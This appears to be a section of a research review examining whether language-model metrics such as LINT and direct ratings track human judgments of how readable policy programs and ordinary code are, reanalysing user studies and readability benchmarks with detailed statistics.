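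Changing the names in a program doesn't change its output, but it usually lowered models' accuracy at predicting that output too. Llama 4 Maverick's accuracy on the programming-contest solutions fell from 80.2% to 56.4% when the new names all looked alike. Memorization seems to be part of the reason. When Le, Pham and colleagues changed the inputs, Llama 4 Maverick still gave the answer to the old input nine times with the original names, but only five times with the look-alike names. *Post-Hoc Attention Steering of Large Language Models for Robust Code Understanding* (2026) describes a similar shortcut, in which a model given a method called `binomialCoefficient` used the textbook formula instead of tracing the code.

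This matters for LINT because commands such as `harvest` and `attack` carry much of a policy program's meaning. Bashir and colleagues did not try it, but a researcher could replace these commands with nonsense words in both the program and the description of the DSL, then measure how far the score falls. The program's length and structure would stay the same, so this test would avoid the main weakness of the useless-code test.

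Strong models still make mistakes with names. *Poisoned Identifiers Survive LLM Deobfuscation* (2026) found that Claude Opus 4.6 kept wrong but plausible names in the code it reconstructed. *More Context, Mixed Results* (2026) tested three models on 175,864 Java methods and found that the best set-up for spotting obfuscated names was not the best for recovering meaningful ones.

### A stronger reader may fail the test

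A new model that ignored useless code perfectly would rebuild all three versions of a MicroRTS policy equally well, and each might score 0.95. LINT would then fail the obfuscation test, even though people would still find the cluttered versions tiresome to read. LINT can only pass if the model rebuilds obfuscated programs less well, and ideally the model should have trouble with the same code that people do.

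*Do Machines Struggle Where Humans Do?* (Le, Nguyen and Nguyen, 2026) reused an earlier study in which 50 computer science students predicted the output of short Python and JavaScript functions, and gave the same functions to seven small open models. Some versions of the functions had meaningless or misleading names. Others had flattened control flow, which breaks the code into pieces and makes it hard to see the order in which they run.

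The students answered 40.5% of questions correctly for the original code and 31.1% for a version with both meaningless names and flattened control flow. However, the most experienced students did better with misleading names than with the original ones, at 55.6% against 40.5%. The group was small, so this may be noise, but it is a reason to check that obfuscated code is harder for the intended readers.

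Across tasks, the rank correlation between a model's accuracy and the students' accuracy was between 0.30 and 0.47 for the four reasoning models and 0.10 or less for the other three. The model with the highest correlation, Phi-4 Mini, answered only 3% to 6% of questions correctly, while the most accurate model had a correlation of 0.37. Researchers would probably use far larger models for LINT, so the exact figures may not carry over. But the results suggest that the most capable model is not necessarily the one whose accuracy varies across tasks most like people's.

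Effort might still distinguish easy code from hard code when accuracy no longer does. Le, Nguyen and Nguyen found that models wrote longer chains of reasoning on the tasks they more often got wrong, but the effect of obfuscation itself was small. Correct answers averaged 911 tokens (word fragments) for the original code and 976 for code with flattened control flow. The students' response times, by contrast, jumped as soon as the names lost their meaning and then stayed about the same as the obfuscation got heavier.

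## Tests against people who read the same policies

Bashir and colleagues ran two user studies for the later preprint, one on Karel programs and one on MicroRTS programs. They compared people's answers with the LINT scores and GPT-4's direct ratings.

### Who took part

Participants were recruited through the mailing lists of two computing science departments in different countries, one for the Karel study and the other for the MicroRTS study.

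| | Karel | MicroRTS |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 33 | 60 |
| Men and women | 22 and 11 | 50 and 10 |
| Average age | 23.4 | 23.7 |
| Self-rated programming skill (1 = beginner, 4 = expert) | 2.68 | 1.78 |
| Programs | 5 | 4 |

The MicroRTS participants rated themselves as less experienced and had to read a less familiar language, so the results of the two studies are hard to compare directly.

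The published averages don't quite fit these numbers of participants. In the Karel study, 0.312 of participants answered one question correctly, which fits 10 people out of 32 but no whole number out of 33. All the Karel averages fit 32 people and all the MicroRTS averages fit 63, so the calculations below use those numbers.

After the tutorial and review questions, participants rated each program from 1 to 5 and picked the video that best matched its behaviour. The rating always came first, so the videos couldn't influence it. The programs appeared in random order.

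Bashir and colleagues don't state how many videos each question offered, so the chance level is unknown. Someone guessing would be right 25% of the time with four videos, 33% with three and 50% with two.

### Results for Karel

Besides StairClimber and Maze, the study used programs for three other Karel tasks. Karel has to put a marker in each corner of the grid in FourCorners, put one in every cell in Seeder, and, in TopOff, add a second marker wherever the bottom row already has one.

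| Program | LINT score | Average rating | Chose the right video | Direct rating by GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| StairClimber | 0.932 | 4.25 | 24 of 32 (75%) | 0.82 |
| Maze | 0.626 | 4.03 | 22 of 32 (69%) | 0.58 |
| FourCorners | 0.012 | 2.94 | 18 of 32 (56%) | 0.66 |
| Seeder | 0.016 | 2.53 | 21 of 32 (66%) | 0.73 |
| TopOff | 0.046 | 3.09 | 10 of 32 (31%) | 0.72 |

The ratings support one of the preprint's main claims, that policy programs vary a lot in how interpretable people find them.

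Bashir and colleagues put StairClimber and Maze in a more interpretable group and the other three in a less interpretable one. The first group has a higher average rating (4.14 against 2.85), more correct video answers (72% against 51%) and a higher LINT score (0.779 against 0.024). GPT-4's direct ratings are 0.70 for both groups.

The researchers don't say whether they chose the groups before seeing the results. If they chose the groups afterwards, a difference between them is not surprising. Still, LINT's top two programs were also people's top two, which would happen one time in ten with a random ranking.

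### Results for MicroRTS

Here the programs were two policies drawn at random from the obfuscation experiment and a heavily obfuscated version of each.

| Program | LINT score | Average rating | Chose the right video | Direct rating by GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First policy | 0.754 | 3.90 | 35 of 63 (56%) | 0.39 |
| Second policy | 0.835 | 3.90 | 37 of 63 (59%) | 0.68 |
| First policy, obfuscated | 0.712 | 3.40 | 31 of 63 (49%) | 0.64 |
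| Second policy, obfuscated | 0.695 | 3.19 | 25 of 63 (40%) | 0.75 |

Obfuscation significantly lowered people's ratings of both policies. It also lowered the number of correct video answers, but that drop was not statistically significant. The same people apparently read both versions of each policy, and since the two versions are meant to behave identically, some may have reused their answer from one for the other. This would make the drop in comprehension look smaller than it was.

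GPT-4 gave its highest direct rating to the obfuscated second policy, which people rated lowest and understood least.

People gave the unaltered policies a fairly high rating of 3.90, yet more than 40% of them then chose the wrong video. People are similarly overconfident about ordinary code. *On Behavioral Alignment of Model-Code and Human-Code Understandability via Behavioral Proxies* (Rong, Yadavally and colleagues, 2026) reanalyses an earlier study in which 63 students and professional developers made 444 assessments of Java code. The participants said they understood the code 69.5% of the time, but got at least half of the test questions right only 50.2% of the time.

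### Why the reported correlations are low

Bashir and colleagues report these correlations between the two kinds of model score and people's answers:

| | Karel, ratings | Karel, video answers | MicroRTS, ratings | MicroRTS, video answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LINT score | 0.447 | 0.204 | 0.278 | 0.126 |
| Direct rating | 0.02 | −0.03 | −0.16 | −0.07 |

The figures for ratings are rank correlations. The figures for video answers are point-biserial correlations, which are Pearson correlations where one variable has only two values, here right or wrong. All four LINT correlations are statistically significant by the preprint's tests.

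These figures compare LINT with individual answers, not with the average for each program, so a correlation of 0.126 is less weak than it sounds. The published averages are enough to check this for the video answers. Treating each participant's answer as a separate data point gives 0.20 for Karel and 0.13 for MicroRTS, which matches the preprint.

No score for a program can predict individual answers very well, because people answer differently about the same program. TopOff has one LINT score, but 10 people chose the right video for it and 22 chose a wrong one. Even a score that matched the average success on every program would reach a correlation of only 0.31 for Karel and 0.15 for MicroRTS. LINT's correlations of 0.204 and 0.126 look much better compared with those limits.

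This also supports one of the explanations Bashir and colleagues suggest in the preprint, that the correlations are weaker in MicroRTS because its programs differ less in interpretability. For video answers, the highest possible correlation in MicroRTS is less than half that in Karel, so LINT's correlation would probably have been lower there anyway.

### Ranking the five Karel programs

Another test of LINT is whether it ranks the programs in the same order as people do. The preprint doesn't report this comparison, so the ranks below are calculated from its published averages. Rank 1 is the most interpretable program.

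| Program | Rank by LINT | Rank by rating | Rank by video answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| StairClimber | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Maze | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| TopOff | 3 | 3 | 5 |
| Seeder | 4 | 5 | 3 |
| FourCorners | 5 | 4 | 4 |

With five programs, rho is 1 − 6S/120, where S is again the sum of the squared rank differences.

| Comparison | S | Rho | Two-sided p |
|---|---|---|---|
| LINT and ratings | 0 + 0 + 0 + 1 + 1 = 2 | 0.9 | 0.08 |
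| LINT and video answers | 0 + 0 + 4 + 1 + 1 = 6 | 0.7 | 0.23 |
| Ratings and video answers | 0 + 0 + 4 + 4 + 0 = 8 | 0.6 | 0.35 |

LINT agrees with each human measure more closely than the two human measures agree with each other. This would be impressive if it held up with more programs.

Five programs are too few to rule out chance as the explanation for a rho of 0.9. The p-value is the chance that a random ranking would match at least this strongly, in either direction. Of the 120 ways to rank five programs, five give a rho of 0.9 or more and another five give −0.9 or less, so p is 10/120, or about 0.08. Only a perfect match or a complete reversal would give a p-value below the usual threshold of 0.05.

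LINT ranks the four MicroRTS programs in the same order as the video answers, but with only four programs, even a perfect match can't give a p-value below 0.08. Two of the four are also obfuscated versions of the other two, so much of that order was predictable from the design.

### Why more participants would not help

The preprint reports p < 0.05 for Karel, while the ranking above gives p = 0.08 at best. The results differ because the preprint's test counts about 160 separate answers, although LINT made only five predictions, one for each program.

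Computing students might find the Maze program easy because they already know to follow the right-hand wall out of a maze. All 32 participants might then rate it highly for that reason, which has nothing to do with LINT. Recruiting 3,000 more students would make the average rating for Maze very precise, but only testing more programs could show whether LINT's high score for Maze was a lucky guess.

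The number of programs a study needs depends on how strong the true relationship is. If the true correlation were 0.5, a study would need about 30 programs to have an 80% chance of detecting it. That number is realistic. *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations* (2025) compared language models with a person on 56 features inside a neural network, using a task in which the rater spots an example that doesn't belong. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's accuracy had a Pearson correlation of 0.84 with the person's. With 56 items, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.74 to 0.90, which is narrow enough to be useful.

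The Karel programs also solve five different tasks. A program might get a low rating because its code is hard to read or because its task is harder to picture, and the study can't separate the two. The MicroRTS study handles this better because it compares two versions of the same policy, but it has only two such pairs.

### Are small gaps between programs to blame?

Bashir and colleagues argue that LINT works when programs differ a lot in interpretability but is less reliable when they are close. It can't distinguish FourCorners from Seeder, and they say the gap in people's ratings (2.94 against 2.53) may be too small to matter in practice.

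This explanation fits the ratings well. The preprint tests all ten pairs of Karel programs and finds a significant difference in seven. LINT orders six of those seven correctly, and the exception is FourCorners and Seeder. But each of the six pairs compares StairClimber or Maze with one of the other three programs. The study therefore shows that LINT made one broad distinction correctly, and provides little evidence about whether it can make finer ones.

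The explanation does not work for measured comprehension. People chose the right video 66% of the time for Seeder and 31% of the time for TopOff. This gap is statistically significant and one of the largest in the study, but LINT gave TopOff the higher score. LINT also scored TopOff above FourCorners, for which people chose the right video 56% of the time. The margins of error around the LINT scores don't overlap for either pair, so random variation between runs is an unlikely cause.

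### Were some videos too easy to rule out?

The other explanation concerns Seeder's videos. A few participants said they could easily eliminate some of the options, which could have raised Seeder's 66% without anyone understanding the program better.

That is plausible, because the code is confusing. The last two of the 13 lines in Seeder's program can never run, because they follow a loop that ends only if Karel is standing on a marker, and every pass through the loop leaves Karel in an empty cell. Another line tells Karel to pick up a marker where there is never one. The search therefore produced the same kind of useless code that Bashir and colleagues added to other programs to obfuscate them, and people gave this program the lowest rating of the five.

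If Seeder's videos had been harder to eliminate and its success rate had been the lowest of the five, the rank correlation between ratings and video answers would have been 0.9 instead of 0.6. Easy videos could therefore explain most of the disagreement between the two human measures. But the rank correlation between LINT and the video answers would have stayed at 0.7, because FourCorners and TopOff would still have been in the wrong order.

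If Seeder's success rate had been 31%, like TopOff's, the reported correlation with individual answers would have risen from 0.20 to 0.31. Harder videos would have separated the top two programs from the rest more clearly, but they would not have improved LINT's order within the bottom three.

TopOff's own result is also hard to interpret. With 10 correct answers out of 32, the 95% confidence interval for the true success rate runs from about 18% to 49%. If there were three or four videos, people may have been guessing.

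### Why did three programs score almost zero?

People rated FourCorners at 2.94, close to the middle of the scale, and more than half of them chose the right video. But its LINT score was 0.012. That is strangely low even for a program that nobody understands, because Karel has five actions, and choosing one at random at each step would match the original program about 20% of the time.

The rebuilt programs must often have failed in some way other than choosing the wrong action, perhaps by stopping early. Seeder's original program never stops by itself, so if the metric covers the whole run, a rebuilt version that stopped after a few steps would miss nearly all of the original's actions.

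They may also have contained grammatical errors that prevented them from running. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2025) also worked with Karel and found, in *Synthesizing Programmatic Reinforcement Learning Policies with Large Language Model Guided Search*, that language models struggle to write grammatically correct programs in a DSL. The warnings about spaces and brackets in LINT's Karel prompt suggest that Bashir and colleagues had the same problem. The three programs with scores near zero are also the longest of the five, which gave a model more chances to make such errors.

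If grammar was the main cause, LINT separated the Karel programs partly by how hard they are to write in an awkward notation, which is different from how hard they are to read. The number of rebuilt programs that failed to run would settle this, but the preprint doesn't report it.

### Does the description make the difference?

LINT and the direct rating both used GPT-4, but only LINT correlated with people's answers. Bashir and colleagues attribute this to what they call the natural-language bottleneck, which means that a program scores well only if it can be reconstructed from a description in ordinary language.

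The hypothesis is reasonable, but the two methods differ in several other ways. For LINT, GPT-4 writes several paragraphs about a single program. For the direct rating, it receives the whole list of programs at once and is limited to two lines of output, one for the scores and one for the ranking. GPT-4 therefore couldn't write out an analysis of each program before rating it, and models of that generation usually did better on hard problems when they could write out their reasoning first. LINT also ends with a computer running the rebuilt program, while the direct rating has no such step.

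The wording of the rating prompt could also have affected the ratings. Bashir and colleagues asked GPT-4 to consider how clearly it could understand the program's behaviour, "especially in terms of decision-making and strategic planning". The obfuscated MicroRTS programs have more conditions and mention more types of unit, which could make them look more strategic and might explain why GPT-4 rated them higher. This is hard to tell because the study used only one prompt and one model.

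A better test would change one thing at a time. For example, GPT-4 could write the same description it writes for LINT and then rate the program. If those ratings matched people's, the benefit would come from writing the description rather than from rebuilding the program. If they were still useless, the case for the bottleneck would be much stronger.

An even simpler comparison is with the length of the program. The five Karel programs have 5, 7, 12, 13 and 14 lines, in the order StairClimber, Maze, FourCorners, Seeder and TopOff. (The preprint lists 12 for Seeder, but the printed program has 13.) Ranking them from shortest to longest gives these results, again calculated from the published averages:

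| Measure | Rank correlation with ratings, Karel | Rank correlation with video answers, Karel |
|---|---|---|
| LINT score | 0.9 | 0.7 |
| Fewest lines | 0.7 | 0.9 |
| Direct rating | 0.1 | 0.3 |

Counting lines, which needs no language model and no bottleneck, did about as well as LINT in both studies. It matched people's ratings less closely than LINT did, but matched their comprehension more closely. In predicting individual video answers, it had a correlation of 0.24 against LINT's 0.20 for Karel, and both had 0.13 in MicroRTS. The studies used too few programs for any of these differences to mean much.

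Bashir and colleagues consider line counts but reject them, mainly because the C contest entries are so short. This is a good argument against length as a general measure. However, they assumed an interpretability of 1 for the plain C programs and 0 for the contest entries instead of having people rate them. They haven't shown that LINT is better than counting lines for programs that a search produced and people read.

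The LINT paper concludes that LINT can serve as a "reliable metric" of policy interpretability. The user studies are too small to support that, but they do support the weaker claim that LINT can separate very readable policies from much less readable ones, at least in Karel.

### Has anyone repeated the comparison?

No published study seems to have repeated the test with a newer model or other policies, so all the evidence that LINT agrees with people comes from nine programs and GPT-4, which is now several generations old. Bashir's CV dates the preprint to October 2024, and Bashir's website still listed it as under review in June 2026.

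The closest later test, by Rong and colleagues, used ordinary Java code. They had nine models write 50 summaries of each piece of code and scored the summaries in three ways. The first score measures how similar a model's summaries are to each other, on the theory that a model that understands the code will describe it consistently. The second compares the summaries with one by a stronger model, and the third has a stronger model judge whether they are correct. Like LINT, all three test whether a model can describe the code, but none involves rebuilding it.

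The results were poor for readers in general. Rong and colleagues report the AUC, which is the chance that a piece of code people understood gets a higher score than one they didn't. A coin toss would give 0.5, and the three scores ranged from 0.38 to 0.58 depending on the model. The F1-score, another measure, was about 73% for most of the models, but labelling every case as understandable would give the same result, because people understood 57% of the cases.

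Agreement was better with professional developers. For this group, one model reached an AUC of 0.71 when its summaries were compared with a stronger model's, and another setup reached 0.74. These are the highest values across many thresholds, so they are probably too optimistic. For undergraduates and master's students, the AUC stayed close to 0.5. This is a concern for LINT because its participants came from university mailing lists and were about 23 years old on average, so most were probably students.

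Other studies have reached different conclusions about whether models and people have trouble with the same code. *How do Humans and LLMs Process Confusing Code?* (2025) compared programmers' neurophysiological responses with a model's perplexity, which measures how unexpected each piece of text is to the model. Both tended to spike at the same places in the code. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) found that traditional measures of how complex code is for people only weakly predicted whether language models understood it (AUC 0.63). Both findings could be true, because those measures don't reliably predict what people understand either.

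New user studies of policies could provide the missing data. In *ReShap*, Qian, Guo and Zhao (2026) trained decision trees and regression formulas to imitate neural networks that play Atari games. They showed people these simpler policies with selected game states and asked which action the agent would take. They also had people watch clips of the original and simplified policies playing and rate their trust in each from 1 to 5. The prediction task has a clear right answer and doesn't depend on a choice of videos, so it would avoid the problem with Seeder. A researcher could give the same policies and states to a current language model and compare its scores with people's predictions.

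## Language-model ratings compared with human ratings of ordinary code

Nine policy programs are too few to show whether language models rate readability the way people do, but ordinary software provides far more evidence. For *Learning a Metric for Code Readability* (Buse and Weimer, 2010), 120 students rated 100 short pieces of Java from 1 to 5, producing 12,000 judgments. Dorn's *A General Software Readability Model* reports ratings of 360 pieces of code in three languages from more than 5,000 people. Researchers have since used these and similar collections to test language models.

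These collections record perceived interpretability, not comprehension, so they can test direct rating but reveal little about LINT or simulation tests.

Some of the findings may not carry over to policy programs, because a search for a policy doesn't choose names, write comments or follow layout conventions as programmers do. In Karel and MicroRTS, the designers of the language fixed the name of every command, and the programs have no comments. This removes some features that can mislead a model. *Don't Judge Code by Its Cover* (2025) found that longer variable names, or comments asserting that the code is right, made language models more likely to accept wrong code as correct. But without chosen names and comments, a model also lacks cues it may rely on when it rates readability.

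### Ten models and 656 pieces of code

*Human-Aligned Code Readability Assessment with Large Language Models* (Ouédraogo, Li and colleagues, 2025) presents CoReEval, a benchmark of over 1.4 million model ratings of code in Java, Python and CUDA, a language for programming graphics chips. The ten models included GPT-4o, Claude 3 Sonnet and six small open models. Each gave a score from 0 to 20 with a short justification, and the researchers converted the scores to the 1-to-5 scale that the human raters had used.

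The models were generous. They called 65% of the code readable, compared with 44% for people. For CUDA the figures were 49% and 16%.

The language models also ranked the code poorly, which generous scoring alone would not explain. Their rank correlation with human scores was 0.25 for Java and about zero for Python and CUDA. An older statistical model with 104 hand-designed features reached 0.27 on Java. The language-model figures seem to pool all ten models, so some may have done better than these figures suggest.

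Ouédraogo and colleagues also varied the prompt and measured the effect by the mean absolute error, the average distance between a model's score and the human score on the 1-to-5 scale.

| What changed | Setting | Mean absolute error |
|---|---|---|
| Persona | Software engineering student | 0.69 |
| | Experienced senior engineer | 0.70 |
| Prompting strategy | Plain request | 0.89 |
| | Step-by-step reasoning | 0.93 |
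| | Imaginary panel that agrees on a score | 1.04 |
| | Request with rated examples | 1.08 |
| Criteria, all code | Generic | 0.983 |
| | Detailed | 0.996 |
| Criteria, ordinary Java code | Generic | 0.967 |
| | Detailed | 1.012 |
| Criteria, Java test code | Generic | 0.882 |
| | Detailed | 0.835 |

Errors are comparable only within each group of rows, because the paper evidently averages the ratings differently from one comparison to the next.

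The persona made almost no difference to the ratings. So, at least with these models and prompts, telling the model to rate a policy program as a beginner would not have helped someone who wanted a program that beginners can read.

The more elaborate strategies had higher error than the plain request, but this doesn't show that they ranked code worse. Suppose people give five programs average scores of 2.6, 3.0, 3.4, 3.8 and 4.2. A judge that gives every program 3.4 has an error of only 0.48, although it can't tell the programs apart. A judge that scores every program one point too high has an error of 1.0 but ranks all five correctly. In CoReEval, the panel and the rated examples produced the highest average scores, at 3.92 and 3.86 compared with 3.57 for the plain request, so at least part of their extra error probably came from scoring too high.

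The detailed criteria for ordinary code included nesting, length and clarity of purpose. They came from research on what developers value, including a survey in *Assessing Consensus of Developers' Views on Code Readability* (Sergeyuk, Lvova and colleagues, 2024). The criteria changed the justifications far more than the scores. For ordinary Java code, the share of justifications that mentioned nesting rose from 12% to 85%, while the error in the scores rose slightly. The models also disagreed more with one another. Scores became more accurate only for test code, which checks whether other code works and had its own criteria, such as whether each test has a clear purpose. Ouédraogo and colleagues suggest that explicit criteria help where code follows a standard structure.

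The generic prompt listed six aspects of code. Comments, naming, indentation and structure made up 82% of the aspects mentioned in the models' justifications, and complexity and clarity made up the other 18%. A policy program has no comments or programmer-chosen names, so a model that rates one must rely more on complexity and clarity, which these models mentioned least.

### A 2026 model and a formula from 2011

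The CoReEval models are now old. In October 2026, Wang and Barr tested OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol and DeepSeek-V4-Pro on 1,100 pieces of code from six collections (*Back to the Future*, 2026). They used the plain request with the detailed criteria from CoReEval and averaged three scores for each piece.

The table gives rank correlations with human ratings. The formula uses only three features of the code, and the regression is Wang and Barr's method.

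| Code | Pieces | GPT-6.1 Sol | Formula from 2011 | Regression |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short AI-written Java programs | 17 | 0.759 | 0.500 | 0.869 |
| Three-statement Java snippets | 100 | 0.206 | 0.751 | 0.674 |
| Java methods | 200 | 0.489 | 0.519 | 0.560 |
| Java, Python and CUDA snippets | 360 | 0.521 | 0.470 | 0.552 |
| Java classes | 304 | 0.646 | 0.606 | 0.633 |
| AI-written Java snippets | 119 | 0.604 | 0.324 | 0.540 |
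| Average | | 0.537 | 0.528 | 0.638 |

DeepSeek-V4-Pro averaged 0.513. At first sight, then, a frontier model was barely better than a formula that fits on one line:

z = 8.87 − 0.033V + 0.40L − 1.5H.

V is the Halstead volume, which grows with the number and variety of symbols in the code. L is the number of lines, and H is the entropy, which measures how unpredictable the characters are. A higher z means more readable code. Spreading the same symbols over more lines raises the score, and packing more symbols into the same number of lines lowers it.

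The comparison favors the formula because its creators developed it on the ratings from Buse and Weimer, as Sergeyuk, Serova and colleagues (2024) note in *Reassessing Java Code Readability Models with a Human-Centered Approach*. Those are the ratings of the three-statement snippets in the table, on which the formula does best and GPT-6.1 Sol does worst. Without those snippets, GPT-6.1 Sol averages 0.604 and the formula 0.484.

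Leaving out the collection in which every piece of code has exactly three simple statements also changes the comparison with the regression. The regression's average falls only slightly, to 0.631, but its lead over GPT-6.1 Sol shrinks from 0.101 to 0.027, so most of the lead comes from that collection. Wang and Barr report a 95% confidence interval of 0.038 to 0.165 for the 0.101 lead, but the interval doesn't account for how the lead might change with a different six collections.

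GPT-6.1 Sol's ratings agreed with human ratings better than program length did, unlike GPT-4's in the user studies of policies. Ranking code from fewest to most statements gives an average correlation of 0.361 with human ratings, and GPT-6.1 Sol's correlation was higher than this ranking's in all six collections.

GPT-6.1 Sol also looks much better than the models in CoReEval, which had correlations near zero for Python and CUDA. All of CoReEval's Python and CUDA code came from Dorn's collection, where it reached 0.521. Some of this improvement may come from mixing languages, though. People rated CUDA much lower than Java or Python, so a judge that gave CUDA code low scores would get a positive correlation across the whole collection, even if it couldn't rank two CUDA programs. Wang and Barr don't give separate figures for each language.

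GPT-6.1 Sol might also have done better with a different set-up. Wang and Barr ran it at its lowest reasoning setting and prompted it to give its score before its explanation.

### How the regression uses language models

Wang and Barr's method, BTTF, doesn't ask a language model for an opinion. It takes 11 measurements of the code, some of them with small language models, and combines them with a simple formula:

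predicted readability = b + w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w₁₁x₁₁.

Each x is a measurement, rescaled to be comparable with the others. Each w is a weight, and b is a constant. Wang and Barr use ridge regression, which finds weights that predict the human ratings well but penalizes large weights, so that no measurement gets too much influence by chance. Because the collections use different scales, the formula predicts a percentile within a collection rather than a raw rating.

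Four measurements are counts, such as the number of operators per line and the length of the longest line. Two use embeddings, which represent pieces of text as points in space so that related pieces lie close together. One of them measures how much the names in the code vary in meaning.

The other five use surprisal, which measures how unexpected a piece of code is to a language model, given everything before it. If the model gives the next token a probability of p, the token's surprisal is −log₂ p bits. A probability of 1/8 gives a surprisal of 3 bits, and 1/1,024 gives 10 bits. Wang and Barr measure surprisal separately for different parts of the code, such as the beginnings of names and the most unexpected fixed values.

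All 11 weights are negative, so a higher value on any measurement lowers predicted readability. Operators per line has the largest weight in magnitude, about −0.08, so being one standard deviation above average on it lowers a piece of code's predicted readability by about 8 percentile points.

Wang and Barr got the 0.638 correlation by fitting the formula's weights on five collections and testing it on the sixth, repeating this for each collection. But they had already used all six to choose the measurements. They started with 228 candidates, repeatedly checked which ones helped to separate the more readable half of each collection from the less readable half, and kept the top 11. The choice of measurements therefore depended partly on the ratings in the test collection, although the weights did not, as Wang and Barr acknowledge. The true correlation on a new collection is probably somewhat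 lower than 0.638, and the formula's lead over GPT-6.1 Sol could easily disappear, since it comes mostly from one collection.

The regression also had the advantage of learning from hundreds of human ratings, while GPT-6.1 Sol's prompt contained none. No comparable set of ratings exists for policy programs. Many of the measurements wouldn't transfer either. Karel's language has no variable names, and surprisal would partly measure how unfamiliar the language model is with Karel's notation.

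When Wang and Barr removed the four simple counts, the average correlation fell from 0.638 to 0.475. It fell less, to 0.545, when they removed the five surprisal measurements instead.

### Thirteen ways to make code worse

Wang and Barr also took 100 Java classes and 100 Python classes from well-maintained projects and made each one less readable in 13 ways, one at a time. The edits were meant to leave the code's behavior unchanged. The table shows how often the score fell for some of the edits.

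| Edit | GPT-6.1 Sol, Java | GPT-6.1 Sol, Python | Regression, Java | Regression, Python |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Give things misleading names | 100% | 97.9% | 96.9% | 85.4% |
| Add branches that never run | 100% | 100% | 95.3% | 95.8% |
| Remove about 40% of line breaks | 100% | 92.3% | 99.0% | 85.7% |
| Remove comments | 91.1% | 88.1% | 94.4% | 92.9% |
| Remove variables used only once | 64.7% | 71.4% | 70.6% | 67.9% |
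| Write whole numbers in hexadecimal | 42.1% | 53.3% | 94.7% | 100% |
| All 13 edits | 95.5% | 92.7% | 93.8% | 87.6% |

GPT-6.1 Sol has the best overall figures of any method tested. It lowered its score every time someone added branches that never run. GPT-4 raised its ratings when Bashir and colleagues added similar useless code to MicroRTS policies. Newer models may therefore handle cluttered policies better, although clutter may be easier to recognize in Java than in a language introduced in the prompt.

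The two weak results may not be real failures. Wang and Barr assumed that every edit makes code less readable and didn't have people rate the edited versions. But removing a variable that appears only once can make code clearer, and programmers often prefer hexadecimal for some kinds of numbers. Ties also count as failures. GPT-6.1 Sol gave whole-number scores, so a small edit could easily leave its average unchanged, while the regression can register a tiny difference.

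The overall figures also depend on the mix of edits. Some edits could be made to only a few classes, because many classes have no code that the edit applies to. In Java, 73% of the changed versions involved new names, added code or removed line breaks, and GPT-6.1 Sol gave nearly all of these a lower score than the original.

### Why a good detector can be a poor judge

The 2011 formula did badly on the edits, lowering its score for 33.5% of the changed Java versions and 46.0% of the Python ones, but its average correlation with human ratings was almost the same as GPT-6.1 Sol's. The formula was designed for much shorter pieces of code, which may explain some of its failures, but the result still shows that success on one test doesn't imply success on the other.

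An edit test compares a program with an altered copy of itself, so a model can pass it and still rank different programs in the wrong order. Suppose people would give program A 8 points out of 20 and program B 12. A model rates B correctly but overrates the kind of code in A by 6 points, so it gives A 14 and B 12. When someone garbles the names in both programs, the model lowers its scores to 11 and 9. It passes the edit test both times because each score fell, but it still ranks A above B.

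Any bias that affects both versions of a program equally cancels out in an edit test, but not when the model ranks different programs. An edit test also records only whether the score fell, so a half-point drop for terrible names counts as much as a ten-point drop. To rank programs, the model must decide how bad the names in one are compared with, for example, the long lines in another.

Wang and Barr add that their edits are fairly obvious, while unmodified programs differ in subtler ways. Programs found by a policy search may also differ subtly, and a designer choosing between them needs a ranking. The 0.537 is therefore more relevant than the 95.5%, unless the designer only wants to know whether cleaning up a policy improved it.

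### One snippet, two verdicts

One of the three-statement snippets shows that a model can identify a program's faults and still rate it too highly. The code selects a row in a table of programs, fetches the program in that row, and creates a pop-up menu for it. The first statement calls `changeSelection(row, 0, false, false)`, which doesn't show what the zero or the two "false" values mean. The last statement chains several calls on a 116-character line.

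People gave the snippet an average of 2.6 out of 5, which puts it at about the 15th percentile of the 100 snippets. GPT-6.1 Sol gave it 18 out of 20, at about the 85th percentile of its own scores. DeepSeek-V4-Pro gave it 17. The regression predicted the 13th percentile, mostly because of the number of operators per line and the unusual fixed values.

In its explanation, GPT-6.1 Sol mentions the unexplained values, the uninformative variable name `p` and the long last line. It found most of the problems but hardly took off any points for them.

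The criteria in the prompt are a likely reason. They are structure, nesting, clarity of intent, length, actions per line and reading flow. A snippet with three statements in a row has no nesting and little structure to get wrong, and it can hardly be too long, so it rates well on those three criteria whatever the statements contain. The same is true of most snippets in this collection, since Buse and Weimer deliberately kept them short and simple to focus on low-level details. Structure, nesting and length therefore barely distinguish one snippet from another.

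The prompt doesn't ask about names. Ouédraogo and colleagues picked the six criteria on which developers agreed most, and naming ranked lower. But in the survey by Sergeyuk, Lvova and colleagues, naming was one of the four aspects that correlated most strongly with overall readability. The 0.206 may therefore be due to the prompt as much as the model. Rerunning the 100 snippets with naming and density among the criteria would be an easy way to check.

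Older readability models can make the opposite mistake, rating hard-to-read code as readable. Wang and Barr describe a well-known trick for computing the day of the week that stores the numbers it needs in a text string. All five developers who rated it gave it the lowest score. Four older models placed it between the 74th and 92nd percentiles for readability, but DeepSeek-V4-Pro judged it hard to read. The code is short and tidy, and one has to understand what it does to see why it is confusing.

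### People disagree with one another and with themselves

Sergeyuk, Serova and colleagues asked 390 Java programmers to judge 120 snippets written by ChatGPT, with each programmer judging about seven on average. They measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. Alpha was only 0.14 overall. Agreement rose a little with experience, from 0.04 among beginners to 0.16 among advanced programmers.

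The choice of snippets may have lowered these figures, because raters have few clear differences to agree about when most snippets are readable. A majority of programmers called 93 of the snippets readable and 16 unreadable, with no clear majority on the other 11.

The later survey of ten developers found much better agreement, with an intraclass correlation of 0.78, another measure on which 1 is perfect. All ten rated the same 30 snippets and worked at the software company JetBrains, so they may have shared conventions. But if 0.78 is the reliability of all ten ratings averaged together, the figure for a single developer would be about 0.26, and the two surveys' results would be closer than they seem.

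The same person can also rate code inconsistently. In *Personalized Code Readability Assessment*, Vitale, Guglielmi and colleagues (2025) took 384 random pairs of Java snippets from each of two collections and compared the ratings that one person had given to both snippets in a pair. They called the ratings inconsistent if they could find no reason for them in the code, not even one they disagreed with. For example, one person gave different ratings to two very similar snippets. They judged 32% of the pairs inconsistent in Buse and Weimer's collection of three-statement snippets and 23% in the collection of Java methods.

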